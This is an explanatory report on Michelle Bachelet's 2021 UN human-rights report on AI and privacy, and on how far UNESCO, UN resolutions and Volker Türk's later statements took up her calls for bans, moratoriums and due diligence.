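# Michelle Bachelet's human-rights approach to AI governance and its influence at the UN

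## What did Michelle Bachelet ask for in 2021, and on what legal grounds?

Michelle Bachelet, twice President of Chile, was United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights from September 2018 to August 2022. She argued that governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) on the basis of international human rights law, the treaties and custom that already oblige states to respect and protect people's rights. She thought voluntary ethics codes, which many technology companies were then writing for themselves, were too weak and too variable. She made this case most fully in *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report from her office (OHCHR) to the UN Human Rights Council, dated 13 September 2021 and released two days later. In it she asked states to ban some uses of AI and to suspend others until safeguards exist.

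UN officials call Bachelet's approach human rights-based, meaning that regulators judge a technology by states' existing legal duties and the rights people can enforce. Whether later UN texts followed her depends on exactly what she asked for, which some news coverage reported imprecisely from the first day.

### The office and the commission

The Office of the High Commissioner (OHCHR) is part of the UN Secretariat and has a General Assembly mandate to promote and protect human rights. Digital Watch, in *Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, calls it the principal UN entity in the field. The High Commissioner and her staff can publish findings, advise governments, train judges and criticise in public, but they cannot fine a company or issue binding orders, such as telling a police force to switch off its cameras. When Bachelet described the office's work to a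 General Assembly committee in October 2019, most of her examples were of help that governments had accepted, such as training courts in Tunisia and advising Cameroon, Chile, Honduras, Kenya and Peru on business and human rights, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 19th meeting* (2020). She also told the delegates that their funding for the treaty bodies, the expert committees that monitor compliance with the treaties, had not kept pace with the workload.

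The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, commissioned the AI report in 2019 in resolution 42/15. It asked the High Commissioner to hold an expert seminar on how AI might affect the right to privacy "without proper safeguards", and to report back the following year. OHCHR held the seminar online in May 2020, but postponed the report and delivered it in time for the Council's September 2021 session. Because the Council had asked about privacy, the report discusses policing, welfare and hiring in relation to personal data, and gives autonomous weapons one sentence, on the Secretary-General's call to prohibit them.

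Much of the material in Bachelet's 2021 report was already in UN documents, including reports by Special Rapporteurs, the independent experts whom the Human Rights Council appoints. David Kaye's 2018 report on AI and freedom of expression (A/73/348) supplied the working definition of AI and several of the transparency proposals, including advice that states avoid systems nobody can properly audit. Philip Alston's 2019 report on digital welfare (A/74/493) supplied the warning of a "digital welfare dystopia", in which governments match data without restraint to watch and punish people on benefits. In her own 2020 report on protests (A/HRC/44/24), as UN News reported in *Digital tools being used to track people as never before*, Bachelet asked for a moratorium on facial recognition at peaceful demonstrations until states met conditions such as transparency and oversight. In 2021 she extended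 that request to public spaces generally and carried the earlier conditions over by reference. Because the 2021 report largely consolidates earlier work, it is harder to credit later UN language to her alone.

### The legal test, applied to a public square

The central treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy but does not use the words "necessary" or "proportionate". The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, read those requirements into the article through a 1988 general comment and a line of individual cases, including *Toonen v. Australia*. Bachelet adopted the resulting test. It would apply, for example, to a police force that wants to put cameras on a city square and compare every passing face, live, with a watch list. The software turns each face into a digital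 template, compares it with the stored ones and returns a probability that two faces belong to the same person.

The police first need a basis in law. A statute must permit the interference, conform to the Covenant, and set out in detail the circumstances in which the interference is allowed. A general power to keep order would not be enough. The legislature would have to settle, for example, whose faces may go on the list, who approves a deployment, and how long the police keep images of people who match nobody on the list.

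The aim has to be legitimate too. Finding a murder suspect qualifies, whereas compiling a register of who attends opposition rallies does not.

The necessity test requires evidence, because the state has to assess whether the measure can achieve its objective. Suppose 50,000 people cross the square in a day, five of them are on the list, and the software wrongly matches one face in a thousand. If it finds four of the five, it also flags about fifty people who are not on the list, so more than nine in ten alerts are false. These numbers are invented, but OHCHR warned that a small error rate causes large harm at scale. If the errors fall more heavily on one ethnic group, the police may also breach the Covenant's ban on discrimination.

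Even a system that works must be the least intrusive option. If officers could find the suspect just as well by carrying photographs, or by searching an hour of recorded footage after a crime, the state has to use that method instead.

The next test is proportionality, which weighs a measure's aim against all the harm it does. The cameras affect the privacy of every passer-by, and people who know that the authorities can identify them may also stay away from a meeting or a march. Bachelet added that states must count cumulative effects. A police force that already holds phone-location data and ordinary camera footage must therefore assess the new tool in combination with them. On this reasoning, the cameras might be proportionate for one afternoon during a credible threat to life, but not as a permanent installation.

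Finally, no restriction may impair the essence of the right, however good the reasons. As an example, the report cites the *Schrems* case, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that generalised official access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to respect for private life. A camera network that tracked everyone everywhere could plausibly do the same, though Bachelet did not say at what point camera surveillance would impair the essence of the right.

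Bachelet gave two examples of measures that fail the test outright: laws that make telecoms companies retain everyone's communications data, and compulsory biometric identification for welfare claimants who have no alternative. She welcomed recent efforts to limit or ban live facial recognition but did not class it with these measures. She asked instead for its use to be suspended until the authorities could show that it passes the test.

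### Four sectors and a Dutch court

Most of the report's evidence concerns four areas of use. In policing, national security, criminal justice and border control, agencies feed arrest records, social media posts and travel data into tools that mark places or people as risky. Bachelet argued that such a prediction is only a probability and should not by itself count as reasonable suspicion. She added that software trained on records of past over-policing sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods. She was harsher on systems meant to read emotions from faces. The premise "lacks a solid scientific basis", she wrote, as researchers have found only a weak link between expression and feeling.

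Bachelet's example from public services was a Dutch case that had already been decided. Central and local authorities in the Netherlands had used a system called SyRI to look for welfare fraud by combining previously separate data on employment, housing, education, benefits and health insurance. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped its use because it infringed the right to privacy. Bachelet added that the tool had targeted low-income and minority neighbourhoods, and so in practice discriminated by socioeconomic background. The case is good evidence that a court can stop a system on human-rights grounds, but weaker evidence of the UN's influence, because the court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty that Dutch judges apply directly and that is backed by an international court.

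In employment, her main worries were biased hiring and surveillance. An algorithm that learns from a firm's past preference for white, middle-aged men will keep rating other applicants lower. The pandemic had also extended workplace monitoring into people's homes, and she doubted that consent solves this problem, because an employer can make giving up privacy a condition of the job. The fourth area was the ranking and filtering of online content. A handful of companies hold profiles of billions of people, and their recommendation systems have suggested violent abusers to their victims as possible friends.

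OHCHR drew these examples from submissions by governments and campaign groups, court rulings and published research, and took no measurements of its own. The examples show how each kind of harm comes about but provide little evidence of how often it happens. Bachelet described the report as a snapshot and left health, education, housing and finance for further analysis.

### Bans, moratoriums and lesser duties

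The recommendations in paragraphs 59 to 61 are graded by the principle in paragraph 45: "The higher the risk for human rights, the stricter the legal requirements".

| Measure | Where it applies | Examples, or what would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Uses that cannot comply with human rights law | Social scoring by governments; systems that sort people on discriminatory grounds |
| Moratorium on sale and use | Systems that carry a high risk for human rights | Ends when adequate safeguards are in place |
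| Moratorium on remote biometric recognition | Public spaces | Ends at the earliest when authorities show compliance with privacy standards and no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects, and meet the conditions of the 2020 protest report |
| Due diligence, transparency and remedy | AI systems in general, with stricter demands as risk rises | Impact assessments, notice to the people affected, audits, access to redress |

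For the entry on social scoring, Bachelet cited sources including the draft of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which was then two months old.

In calling for the moratoriums, Bachelet never defined "high risk" or "adequate safeguards". She did name the sectors that legislators should address first, including law enforcement, social protection, employment, health care and education, but a ministry could not tell from that list which products to suspend. The text is also inconsistent on when facial recognition may resume. In paragraph 45, she asks for a halt until it is certain that its use "cannot violate human rights", a condition no police tool could meet, since any tool can be misused. Paragraph 59 sets the more workable conditions in the table and puts the burden of proof on the authority that wants to use the technology. It also covers more than live facial recognition, because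 remote biometric recognition includes identifying people by gait, voice or iris.

Besides the moratoriums, Bachelet asked states and companies to carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and answering for harm to people's rights. They should do this throughout a system's life, consult the people affected and publish the results. If they find a harm that nobody can mitigate, they should stop the use that causes it. She also asked that people know when a machine has helped decide about them, that states keep public registers of the AI tools that most affect rights, and that trade secrecy not block scrutiny. She wanted victims to have access to effective remedies, and companies to run their own complaint procedures and help repair harm they have caused.

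Bachelet's call for a moratorium was limited to AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights. Some summaries dropped that qualifier, which is probably why the call was mistaken for a halt on all AI. UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021) opens with a call for moratoriums on AI systems until safeguards exist, without specifying which systems. Media Rights Agenda's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Calls for Moratorium* (2021) has a headline about the use of AI in general, although its first sentence limits the call to systems that pose a serious risk. DW's headline, *UN urges moratorium on some AI systems* (2021), was accurate, and *U.N. pushed for moratorium on uses of artificial intelligence* (2021), in Thailand's The Nation, limited the call to systems that could put human rights at risk. Bachelet's own press release, which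 Scoop carried as *Artificial Intelligence Risks To Privacy Demand Urgent Action* (2021), refers to "potentially high risk technology" and describes AI as both a possible force for good and capable of "catastrophic" effects.

### Why law and not ethics

Bachelet held this view well before the Council commissioned the 2021 report. In her first months in office, Bachelet (2018) wrote in *Bachelet celebrates 70th anniversary of UDHR* that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights "gives us the principles we need to govern artificial intelligence". The Declaration was a weak legal basis because it is not a treaty. The 2021 report relies mainly on the Covenant, which is a treaty.

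She gave her reasons in April 2019, on a visit to Silicon Valley where she met executives of Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce. Her remarks appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights urges states to adopt "smart mix"* (2019). She said that states around the world had already endorsed the human rights framework, whereas ethics differ between countries and cultures and "can more easily be misused or ignored". She also argued that companies gain too much power when they write their own rules, and that each will write different rules when the whole industry needs common ones.

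She made the case again in New York that October, telling member states that companies now took their problems to their ethics offices, that ethics differ around the world, and that "we need to have a common response", AP reported. Two days later she gave the keynote at a public event on human rights in the digital age, which Alston co-hosted. The panel included Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, and Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Technology and Human Rights* (2019). In November she told a UN forum on business that going digital does not make a process a "human rights-free zone" (*Governments need to step up action for human rights in business activities*, 2019).

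The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner made a similar point in a February 2019 speech, saying that injecting ethics into AI "is not enough". *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights* (Saslow and Lorenz, 2019) also argues that rights offer a clearer legal basis than ethics alone. *Governance with teeth* (2019), from the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, takes a milder line and presents human rights as a way to strengthen ethics initiatives. Bachelet's practice was closer to this than her sharper phrases suggest. She asked for a "smart mix" of measures, and her office started the B-Tech project to help technology companies put rights principles into practice.

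Citizens can use human rights law to challenge a government's regulations as well as a company's conduct, whereas a company's ethics code gives them no argument against a government. Bachelet brought out this advantage only later. In a Geneva speech in April, Bachelet (2022) said that her office had counted over 60 countries that had adopted or were considering new social media laws in the previous two years, and that many of these laws went too far and undermined fundamental rights. She said that any restriction on speech, by a state or a company, must satisfy legality, necessity and proportionality.

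### Is the law too vague and too weak?

Canca (2019), in *Why Ethics Cannot be Replaced by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, called the switch from ethics to rights a shortcut that does not solve the problem. The public square example partly supports Canca's view. Two competent lawyers could agree on every fact about the cameras and still disagree, on moral grounds, about whether catching one suspect justifies scanning 50,000 faces. The legal test still requires that moral judgement, but it settles who must justify the interference and what they have to show, and where courts are independent, a judge can overrule them. Few ethics codes offer that much, so Bachelet still had good reason to prefer the human-rights framework, though she was wrong to suggest that it already contains the answers.

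Enforcement is the harder problem. The Covenant binds only the states that have ratified it, and China, one of the two leading AI powers, had signed but not ratified it when Bachelet reported. The Human Rights Committee can find that a state has violated the Covenant but cannot compel it to stop. Governments also often buy the surveillance technology they are supposed to protect people from.

The legal grounds are weaker still for companies. Bachelet relied on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. The Principles are not a treaty, and they distinguish a state's *duty* to protect people from a company's *responsibility* to respect their rights. No international court can hold a company to that responsibility. In *Opening Statement by Michelle Bachelet, UN High Commissioner for Human Rights*, Bachelet (2019) conceded that unprincipled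 practices still caused preventable suffering even as more companies accepted the responsibility, and she called for legislation.

In 2021 Bachelet looked to states to regulate companies. Article 2 of the Covenant obliges governments to *ensure* rights as well as to refrain from violating them, and OHCHR took this to include laws that protect people's privacy against private firms. Such laws bind companies, and regulators and courts can apply them. The argument is legally sound, but it works only where a parliament acts, and Bachelet's wording was cautious at the decisive point: states "may also require or otherwise incentivize" due diligence by companies. Spyware illustrates the problem with waiting for such laws. Bachelet had wanted a moratorium on trade in surveillance tools since at least 2020. She asked for it again in the Geneva speech, four months before she left office, noting that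 one product, Pegasus, was reportedly in use in 45 countries.

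## How much did her approach shape the UNESCO Recommendation and later UN resolutions?

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021, ten weeks after OHCHR released Bachelet's report. Both texts reject social scoring and put AI under human rights law, but her report can have had little influence on the Recommendation, because government negotiators had finished the UNESCO draft on 25 June and she cited it in her report. Her influence is easiest to show in a resolution that the Human Rights Council passed in October 2021. A General Assembly resolution of March 2024 also includes a weaker version of her call to ban some uses of AI, but not her call to suspend others.

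### How UNESCO's text moved towards human rights law

UNESCO's member states commissioned the Recommendation in November 2019. The Director-General appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020, and by May they had produced UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020). They revised it after a public consultation and sent it that September to governments, which then took over the drafting. About 300 people from 102 member states and 49 observers met online in April and June 2021, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). Between the two sessions, delegates spent 12 days on more than 300 amendments.

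The most important change to the draft between May 2020 and June 2021 was the higher rank given to human rights law, which Bachelet had been pressing for since 2018. In the first preamble, the experts hoped that ethical standards would help states apply international law responsibly, "if this application is in line with ethical frameworks". Read literally, that makes the law subordinate to ethics. Global Partners Digital, a digital-rights group, objected in *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) that some governments use ethics to avoid their legal obligations. In June the governments reversed this order. The preamble of UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) refers to ethical standards "in full respect of international law, in particular human rights law". The rapporteur recorded that some delegates had worried readers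 would conclude that human rights were not fit for purpose, and that they insisted on a clear hierarchy with human rights law at the top. Iran and Russia tried unsuccessfully to delete a reference elsewhere to the "precedence of human rights".

Governments also tightened the test for limiting rights. The September 2020 draft referred to trade-offs between values, which should "take account of" proportionality and legitimate purpose. Under the June text, any limit on human rights must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. This matches most of the test Bachelet set out in September 2021, but omits her last requirement, that no limit may impair the essence of a right.

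Governments also weakened parts of the draft during the negotiations. The experts had given people a "right to be aware" that an algorithm was making decisions about them. Several governments preferred to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration, and the final draft says only that people "should be fully informed". Russia also succeeded in adding "on a voluntary basis" to the clause that asks states to apply the Recommendation. This changed little legally, because a UNESCO recommendation is soft law, meaning that it is not legally binding. Other delegates then argued that because the text was voluntary, its language on business did not need to be weakened as well.

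Global Partners Digital thought the final text was much better grounded in human rights than earlier versions, though it still disliked undefined terms such as "just" societies. Governments accepted Bachelet's argument about which norms should come first, but put it into a voluntary ethics instrument, the form she trusted least.

### OHCHR's part in the drafting

OHCHR had a small, documented part in the drafting of the UNESCO Recommendation. In July 2020 a committee of UN agencies approved joint comments on the experts' first draft. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination lists OHCHR among the twelve bodies that wrote them, with UNESCO in the lead. In the comments, *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, 2020), the agencies asked the experts to tie their principles explicitly to human rights law, to use that law when principles conflict,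 and to be clearer about due diligence. They did not ask for any ban or moratorium.

The experts used at least some of the agencies' comments. The agencies had written that technology should give people "new means to advocate, defend and exercise human rights", and the same words appear in UNESCO's drafts of September 2020 and June 2021. But the agencies credited the idea to Secretary-General António Guterres's Call to Action on human rights, so OHCHR at most helped pass it on. A second passage, on giving AI developers access to good data while protecting privacy, also went into the September draft almost unchanged. The agencies signed the comments jointly, so the comments don't show which lines OHCHR wrote. The rapporteur's account of the 2021 negotiations mentions neither OHCHR nor Bachelet.

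The preamble to UNESCO's Recommendation also refers to resolution 42/15, in which the Human Rights Council commissioned Bachelet's report. That reference appeared in the May 2020 version, 16 months before she reported, so it is evidence of the Council's influence, not hers. Governments moved the preamble's references to two of her other sources, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and Kaye's 2018 report, into an annex of the rapporteur's report, though a later paragraph of the Recommendation still refers states to the Guiding Principles.

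### Social scoring and mass surveillance

The September 2020 draft had no clause on social scoring. By June 2021, paragraph 26 ended with a statement that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Global Partners Digital welcomed the addition and noted that it aligned UNESCO with European Union efforts to ban AI that poses an unacceptable risk. The rapporteur did not record who proposed the clause.

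UNESCO's position on social scoring is more likely to have come from Europe than from OHCHR. When Bachelet called for a ban on social scoring by governments, OHCHR cited a submission from the European Union, a 2020 study for the Council of Europe, and paragraph 26 of UNESCO's June draft in footnote 84. On this point Bachelet borrowed from UNESCO, sensibly using its draft as evidence that governments were already close to agreement.

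The clause on mass surveillance in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is in some ways broader than what Bachelet asked for. It does not distinguish between governments and companies, and it rejects mass surveillance altogether, whereas she asked states to suspend remote biometric recognition in public until they could show that it met certain conditions. But the clause does not define mass surveillance, so a government that regards its camera network as ordinary policing can vote for it without turning off any cameras. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that UNESCO's 193 members included countries known to use AI for such surveillance, but these countries still accepted the clause.

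The Recommendation came with two tools. Countries can use the Readiness Assessment to examine whether their laws, institutions and infrastructure are prepared for AI, and the Ethical Impact Assessment to examine the likely effects of a particular system, including effects on human rights. UNESCO offers both to "interested Member States", a phrase that delegates added during the negotiations. UNESCO later said it was piloting the tools, along with regional roundtables and a network of advisers. Pilots are weak evidence that any government has changed a law or withdrawn a system. Global Partners Digital also saw a risk that an *ethical* assessment might draw attention away from the human rights impact assessments that Bachelet and others wanted.

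### What the Human Rights Council copied

The UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 48/4, *Right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), on 7 October, at the session that received Bachelet's report and 24 days after the report's cover date. The resolution cites her report in a footnote and reuses its language. Bachelet had asked for due diligence throughout the life of any AI system that states or companies "design, develop, deploy, sell, obtain or operate". In paragraph 10, the Council encouraged the same for systems that they "design, develop, deploy or sell or obtain and operate", a list that is hard to explain except by copying. The resolution's call to "enhance efforts to combat discrimination" linked to AI also comes from her recommendations.

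Another trace appears in the preamble, where the Council credited the May 2020 expert seminar with noting the "steadily growing impact" of AI on privacy and with raising concerns about the exchanges of personal data "underlying parts of" AI systems. Those phrases follow Bachelet's own conclusions in paragraph 57 so closely that whoever drafted the resolution evidently had her text to hand.

The Council's resolution is the only text discussed here whose dates, citation and wording all point to Bachelet's influence. The Council would probably have passed some resolution on digital privacy without her, since it had done so before, and it had long used the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. Her contribution was mostly the detail on AI.

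The delegates were selective, however. On due diligence, they changed "recommends" to "encourages", qualified the duty on companies with "where applicable", and left out the word "systematically" and the sentence on regular impact assessments. They also left out the bans and moratoriums. On facial recognition, states are to ensure that the technology does not "enable arbitrary or unlawful surveillance". This reverses the burden of proof, because under Bachelet's recommendation a police force would have to keep its cameras off until it had shown that they met her conditions, whereas the Council's wording lets it keep them on unless someone else shows that the surveillance is unlawful.

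The Council took a similar approach to spyware. Bachelet had wanted a halt to the trade, but the Council called on states to regulate the sale, transfer, use and export of surveillance technologies, and to refrain from using them in ways that breach human rights obligations. It did ask OHCHR for another privacy report, due a year later, which kept the subject on the office's agenda.

### From "ban" to "refrain from or cease"

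The UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, took up the subject two years later. On 19 December 2023 it adopted resolution 78/213, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies*, without a vote. Czechia submitted the text with Mexico, South Africa, the Maldives and the Netherlands, and the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls it the Assembly's first initiative to deal comprehensively with human rights and digital technology. The resolution covers AI, internet shutdowns, the digital divide, racism and surveillance. Because it has so many subjects and sponsors, its adoption is poor evidence for the influence of any one report.

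The General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/265 without a vote in March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 other states backed it. UN News (2024) described it as the Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI. Its main purpose is to spread the benefits of AI for development, but it also calls on states and other stakeholders to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". This criterion is nearly identical to the one in paragraph 59(c) of Bachelet's report, which had asked states to ban applications that "cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law". The resolution also covers systems that pose "undue risks" to the enjoyment of human rights.

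Campaigners noticed the language. In a joint statement that ARTICLE 19 published, civil society groups strongly commended it.

Six months later, in September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad statement of aims for digital cooperation. It affirms human rights law and recognises an OHCHR advisory service on human rights in the digital space, but does not include a call for a ban or moratorium on any kind of AI. The table compares these texts with Bachelet's recommendation.

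| Text | Uses that cannot comply with human rights law | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| OHCHR, 2021 report, para. 59(c) | States should "expressly ban" them | Moratorium on sale and use until adequate safeguards exist |
| UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021 | No general rule; AI "should not be used" for social scoring or mass surveillance | Impact assessment and oversight; no moratorium |
| UN Human Rights Council, resolution 48/4, October 2021 | States should refrain from unlawful uses of surveillance technology | Due diligence, regulation and human oversight; no moratorium |
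| General Assembly resolution 78/265, March 2024 | States and others should "refrain from or cease" using them | The same call where risks are "undue"; no moratorium |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | No ban | No moratorium |

The 2024 change of verb from "ban" to "refrain" has practical consequences. Suppose a government decides that software marketed as detecting lies from faces can never be lawful in police interviews. If it bans the software, no police force in the country may use it, and a court can enforce the ban. If it only refrains from using it, the interior ministry stops, but a city police force may continue and the vendor may still sell to anyone. The Assembly did address its call to "other stakeholders" as well as states, so in principle the vendor's customers should stop too, but there is no penalty for those who don't.

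The Assembly also dropped the word "sale" and gave no examples. Almost any tool has some lawful use, so a test of whether compliance is *impossible* rules out very little unless someone names uses that fail it, as Bachelet had done.

Her treatment of high-risk systems changed the most. A call to cease using systems with "undue risks" lacks a moratorium's start, condition for ending, and authority that must show the condition has been met. The call is formally stricter because it does not provide for resumption, but each government can decide for itself which risks are undue. That latitude probably helped the text pass without a vote.

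The shared criterion is distinctive enough that its most likely source is the formula OHCHR used under Bachelet. The evidence for her influence is weaker here than for resolution 48/4, because the texts are two and a half years apart and by 2024 European legislators had made the idea of prohibiting certain uses of AI familiar to diplomats working on the subject.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

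The Compact also committed governments to creating two bodies, which the General Assembly set up in 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and its reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Its mandate lists human rights as one topic for discussion, and transparency, accountability and human oversight as another. The mandate excludes military AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Human rights law is therefore a topic for discussion at the Dialogue rather than the standard for government decisions that Bachelet had wanted.

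The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. IISD reported that the Panel presented its first report there and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. Human rights was one of the Dialogue's four themes. Panellists in that discussion wanted human rights principles built into AI systems as "concrete obligations, safeguards and red lines", according to eTrade for all, a UN-backed trade partnership.

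The meeting produced no negotiated commitments, only a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas where they saw emerging convergence. The first two concern AI's promise for development and the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills, and the fourth calls for cooperation. The third is that respecting, protecting and promoting human rights, and protecting children in particular, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle". "Considered" is a weak word for an obligation that most of these governments have already accepted by treaty. None of the four points mentions a prohibition or a suspension.

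Rights organisations had asked for much more. Five civil society coalitions gave their views on 31 July in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They called the Dialogue an important start, but found that discussion of human rights had been "uneven" across the themes and that campaigners had few chances to talk directly to governments. They wanted the co-chairs to say that human rights law already applies to AI, and to call for "clear prohibitions or moratoria" on systems that pose unacceptable risks. Their candidates included biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, and AI that meaningfully helps people make chemical or biological weapons.

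That repeats Bachelet's formula from five years earlier, but the coalitions overstated the support for it when they wrote that the General Assembly's 2024 resolution states the demand explicitly. The resolution calls on states and others to stop using certain systems, but it does not call for legislation or a moratorium.

Some governments also want firmer language. The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, used the occasion to call for AI governance to be "firmly anchored in international human rights law", according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. They can raise this again when the Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027. It will have new co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, appointed on 16 October 2026 according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.

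Work on due diligence, the part of Bachelet's report that states copied most closely in 2021, has meanwhile advanced outside the negotiations. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, 180 people attended a follow-up event at the UN's Geneva headquarters. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that OHCHR's B-Tech project and the consultancy BSR used the event to launch joint work on building human rights due diligence into the design of AI products.

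## How did Volker Türk apply the approach to generative AI?

Volker Türk, an Austrian lawyer who has spent most of his career at the UN, succeeded Bachelet in October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He extended her legal argument to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, and his office, OHCHR, set out in more detail the duties states and companies have to people under it. In 2023 Türk merged her call for a moratorium on high-risk systems with her call for bans. In June 2026 OHCHR instead advised states to keep AI out of sensitive settings where they cannot control the risks.

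### What generative AI changed

Most systems in Bachelet's report classify people, identify them or predict their behavior. When a police force scans a square or a welfare office scores claimants, a single authority acts on a person, and a court can ask that authority for its legal basis and reasons.

Responsibility for generated content is spread more widely. Suppose someone makes a fake video of a candidate confessing to fraud and posts it the night before an election. A company trained the model on people's words and pictures without their consent, an anonymous user typed the request, and a platform spread the result. No state has interfered with anyone's rights, so the test of necessity and proportionality does not apply directly, but the state has a duty to protect people from one another. If it does this by restricting what people may generate or post, the restriction limits freedom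 of expression and has to pass the test.

A moratorium is also poorly suited to generative AI. A government can suspend facial recognition in public because the use and the place are clear, but the same language model can draft an essay, a computer program or propaganda. Some developers give their models away, and a halt to sales would not affect these. According to Stanford HAI's *Where Generative AI Meets Human Rights* (2024), freely available tools led to a rapid increase in AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery within a year of ChatGPT's release.

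### The speeches of 2023 and early 2024

Türk's early warnings were general. In a brief statement on 19 February 2023, he said he was "deeply disturbed" by recent advances in AI and asked governments and business for guardrails (Daily Mirror, Sri Lanka, 2023).

He set out a fuller position that July, at an event during the Human Rights Council's session. In *Artificial intelligence must be based on human rights*, Türk (2023) contrasted two schools of regulation. One is based only on risk and relies largely on developers to assess themselves, while the other builds human rights into every stage, from the choice of data to the use of the finished product. He favoured the second, for much the same reasons Bachelet had given against company ethics codes, and added that social media had already shown the bad results of self-regulation. His contrast was too neat, because Bachelet's own demands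 rise with risk, and so do the binding duties in the European Union's AI Act, which Türk praised a few months later.

In the same speech, Türk restated Bachelet's strongest demand with a change. The campaign network Alliance for Universal Digital Rights (AUDRi) repeated his points in a letter of support, *A global agreement on regulating AI* (2023), which Amnesty International also signed. According to the letter, AI that cannot comply with human rights law "must be banned or suspended until such adequate safeguards are in ...". Bachelet had asked for a ban on those systems and, separately, for a moratorium on high-risk systems. Türk's wording allows suspension as an alternative to a ban for the first group and omits the second. For example, if a hiring tool probably discriminates but its developer might be able to fix it, Bachelet's moratorium would cover it if states judged the risk high,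 whereas Türk's wording would cover it only if it *cannot* comply. He may have been shortening her text for a speech.

Türk was much more specific in November 2023, when EU legislators were negotiating the AI Act. Türk (2023), in *Open letter to European Union highlights issues with AI Act*, supported bans on four kinds of system:

- tools that use biometric data to sort people by skin colour, gender or other protected characteristics
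- systems meant to infer emotions
- tools that predict whether a particular individual will commit a crime
- software that scrapes images indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases

Bachelet had doubted the science of emotion recognition and warned against treating predictions as grounds for suspicion, but she had not asked states to ban either technology by name. Türk also opposed a proposal to let companies decide for themselves that their products were not high-risk, and he objected to exemptions for national security, policing and border control.

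The final Act includes several of these bans, mostly in narrower form, and does not apply to national security. Türk was backing proposals already under negotiation, so the Act is poor evidence of his influence. *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a separate group of experts, identifies two remaining gaps: broad exceptions for some high-risk sectors, and freedom for European companies to export systems that the Act bans at home.

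None of the four bans concerns generative AI, and Türk asked mostly for better procedures on that subject. Media Rights Agenda's *UN High Commissioner Urges Global Collaboration for Human Rights-Centric Governance* reported that he called generative AI a "paradox of progress" when he opened a summit in Geneva on 30 November 2023. OHCHR's B-Tech project had convened the summit with two consultancies. Türk said that the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights might not be enough by themselves and that governments needed legal frameworks too. According to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI* (2024), he also found the many policy initiatives then under way mostly inconsistent and often weak on human rights.

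B-Tech had just published a set of papers for companies and regulators, including a taxonomy of generative AI's risks to human rights. The taxonomy starts from rights that states already recognise, such as privacy, free expression and work, and describes how generative AI may harm each of them. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, B-Tech reasons that a rights-based approach directs attention to specific harms to people and gives everyone agreed norms for judging them. A company that tests a chatbot only for accuracy could use the taxonomy to notice that it has not considered children or the artists whose work it used for training. The taxonomy is voluntary and does not tell companies what to do when two rights conflict.

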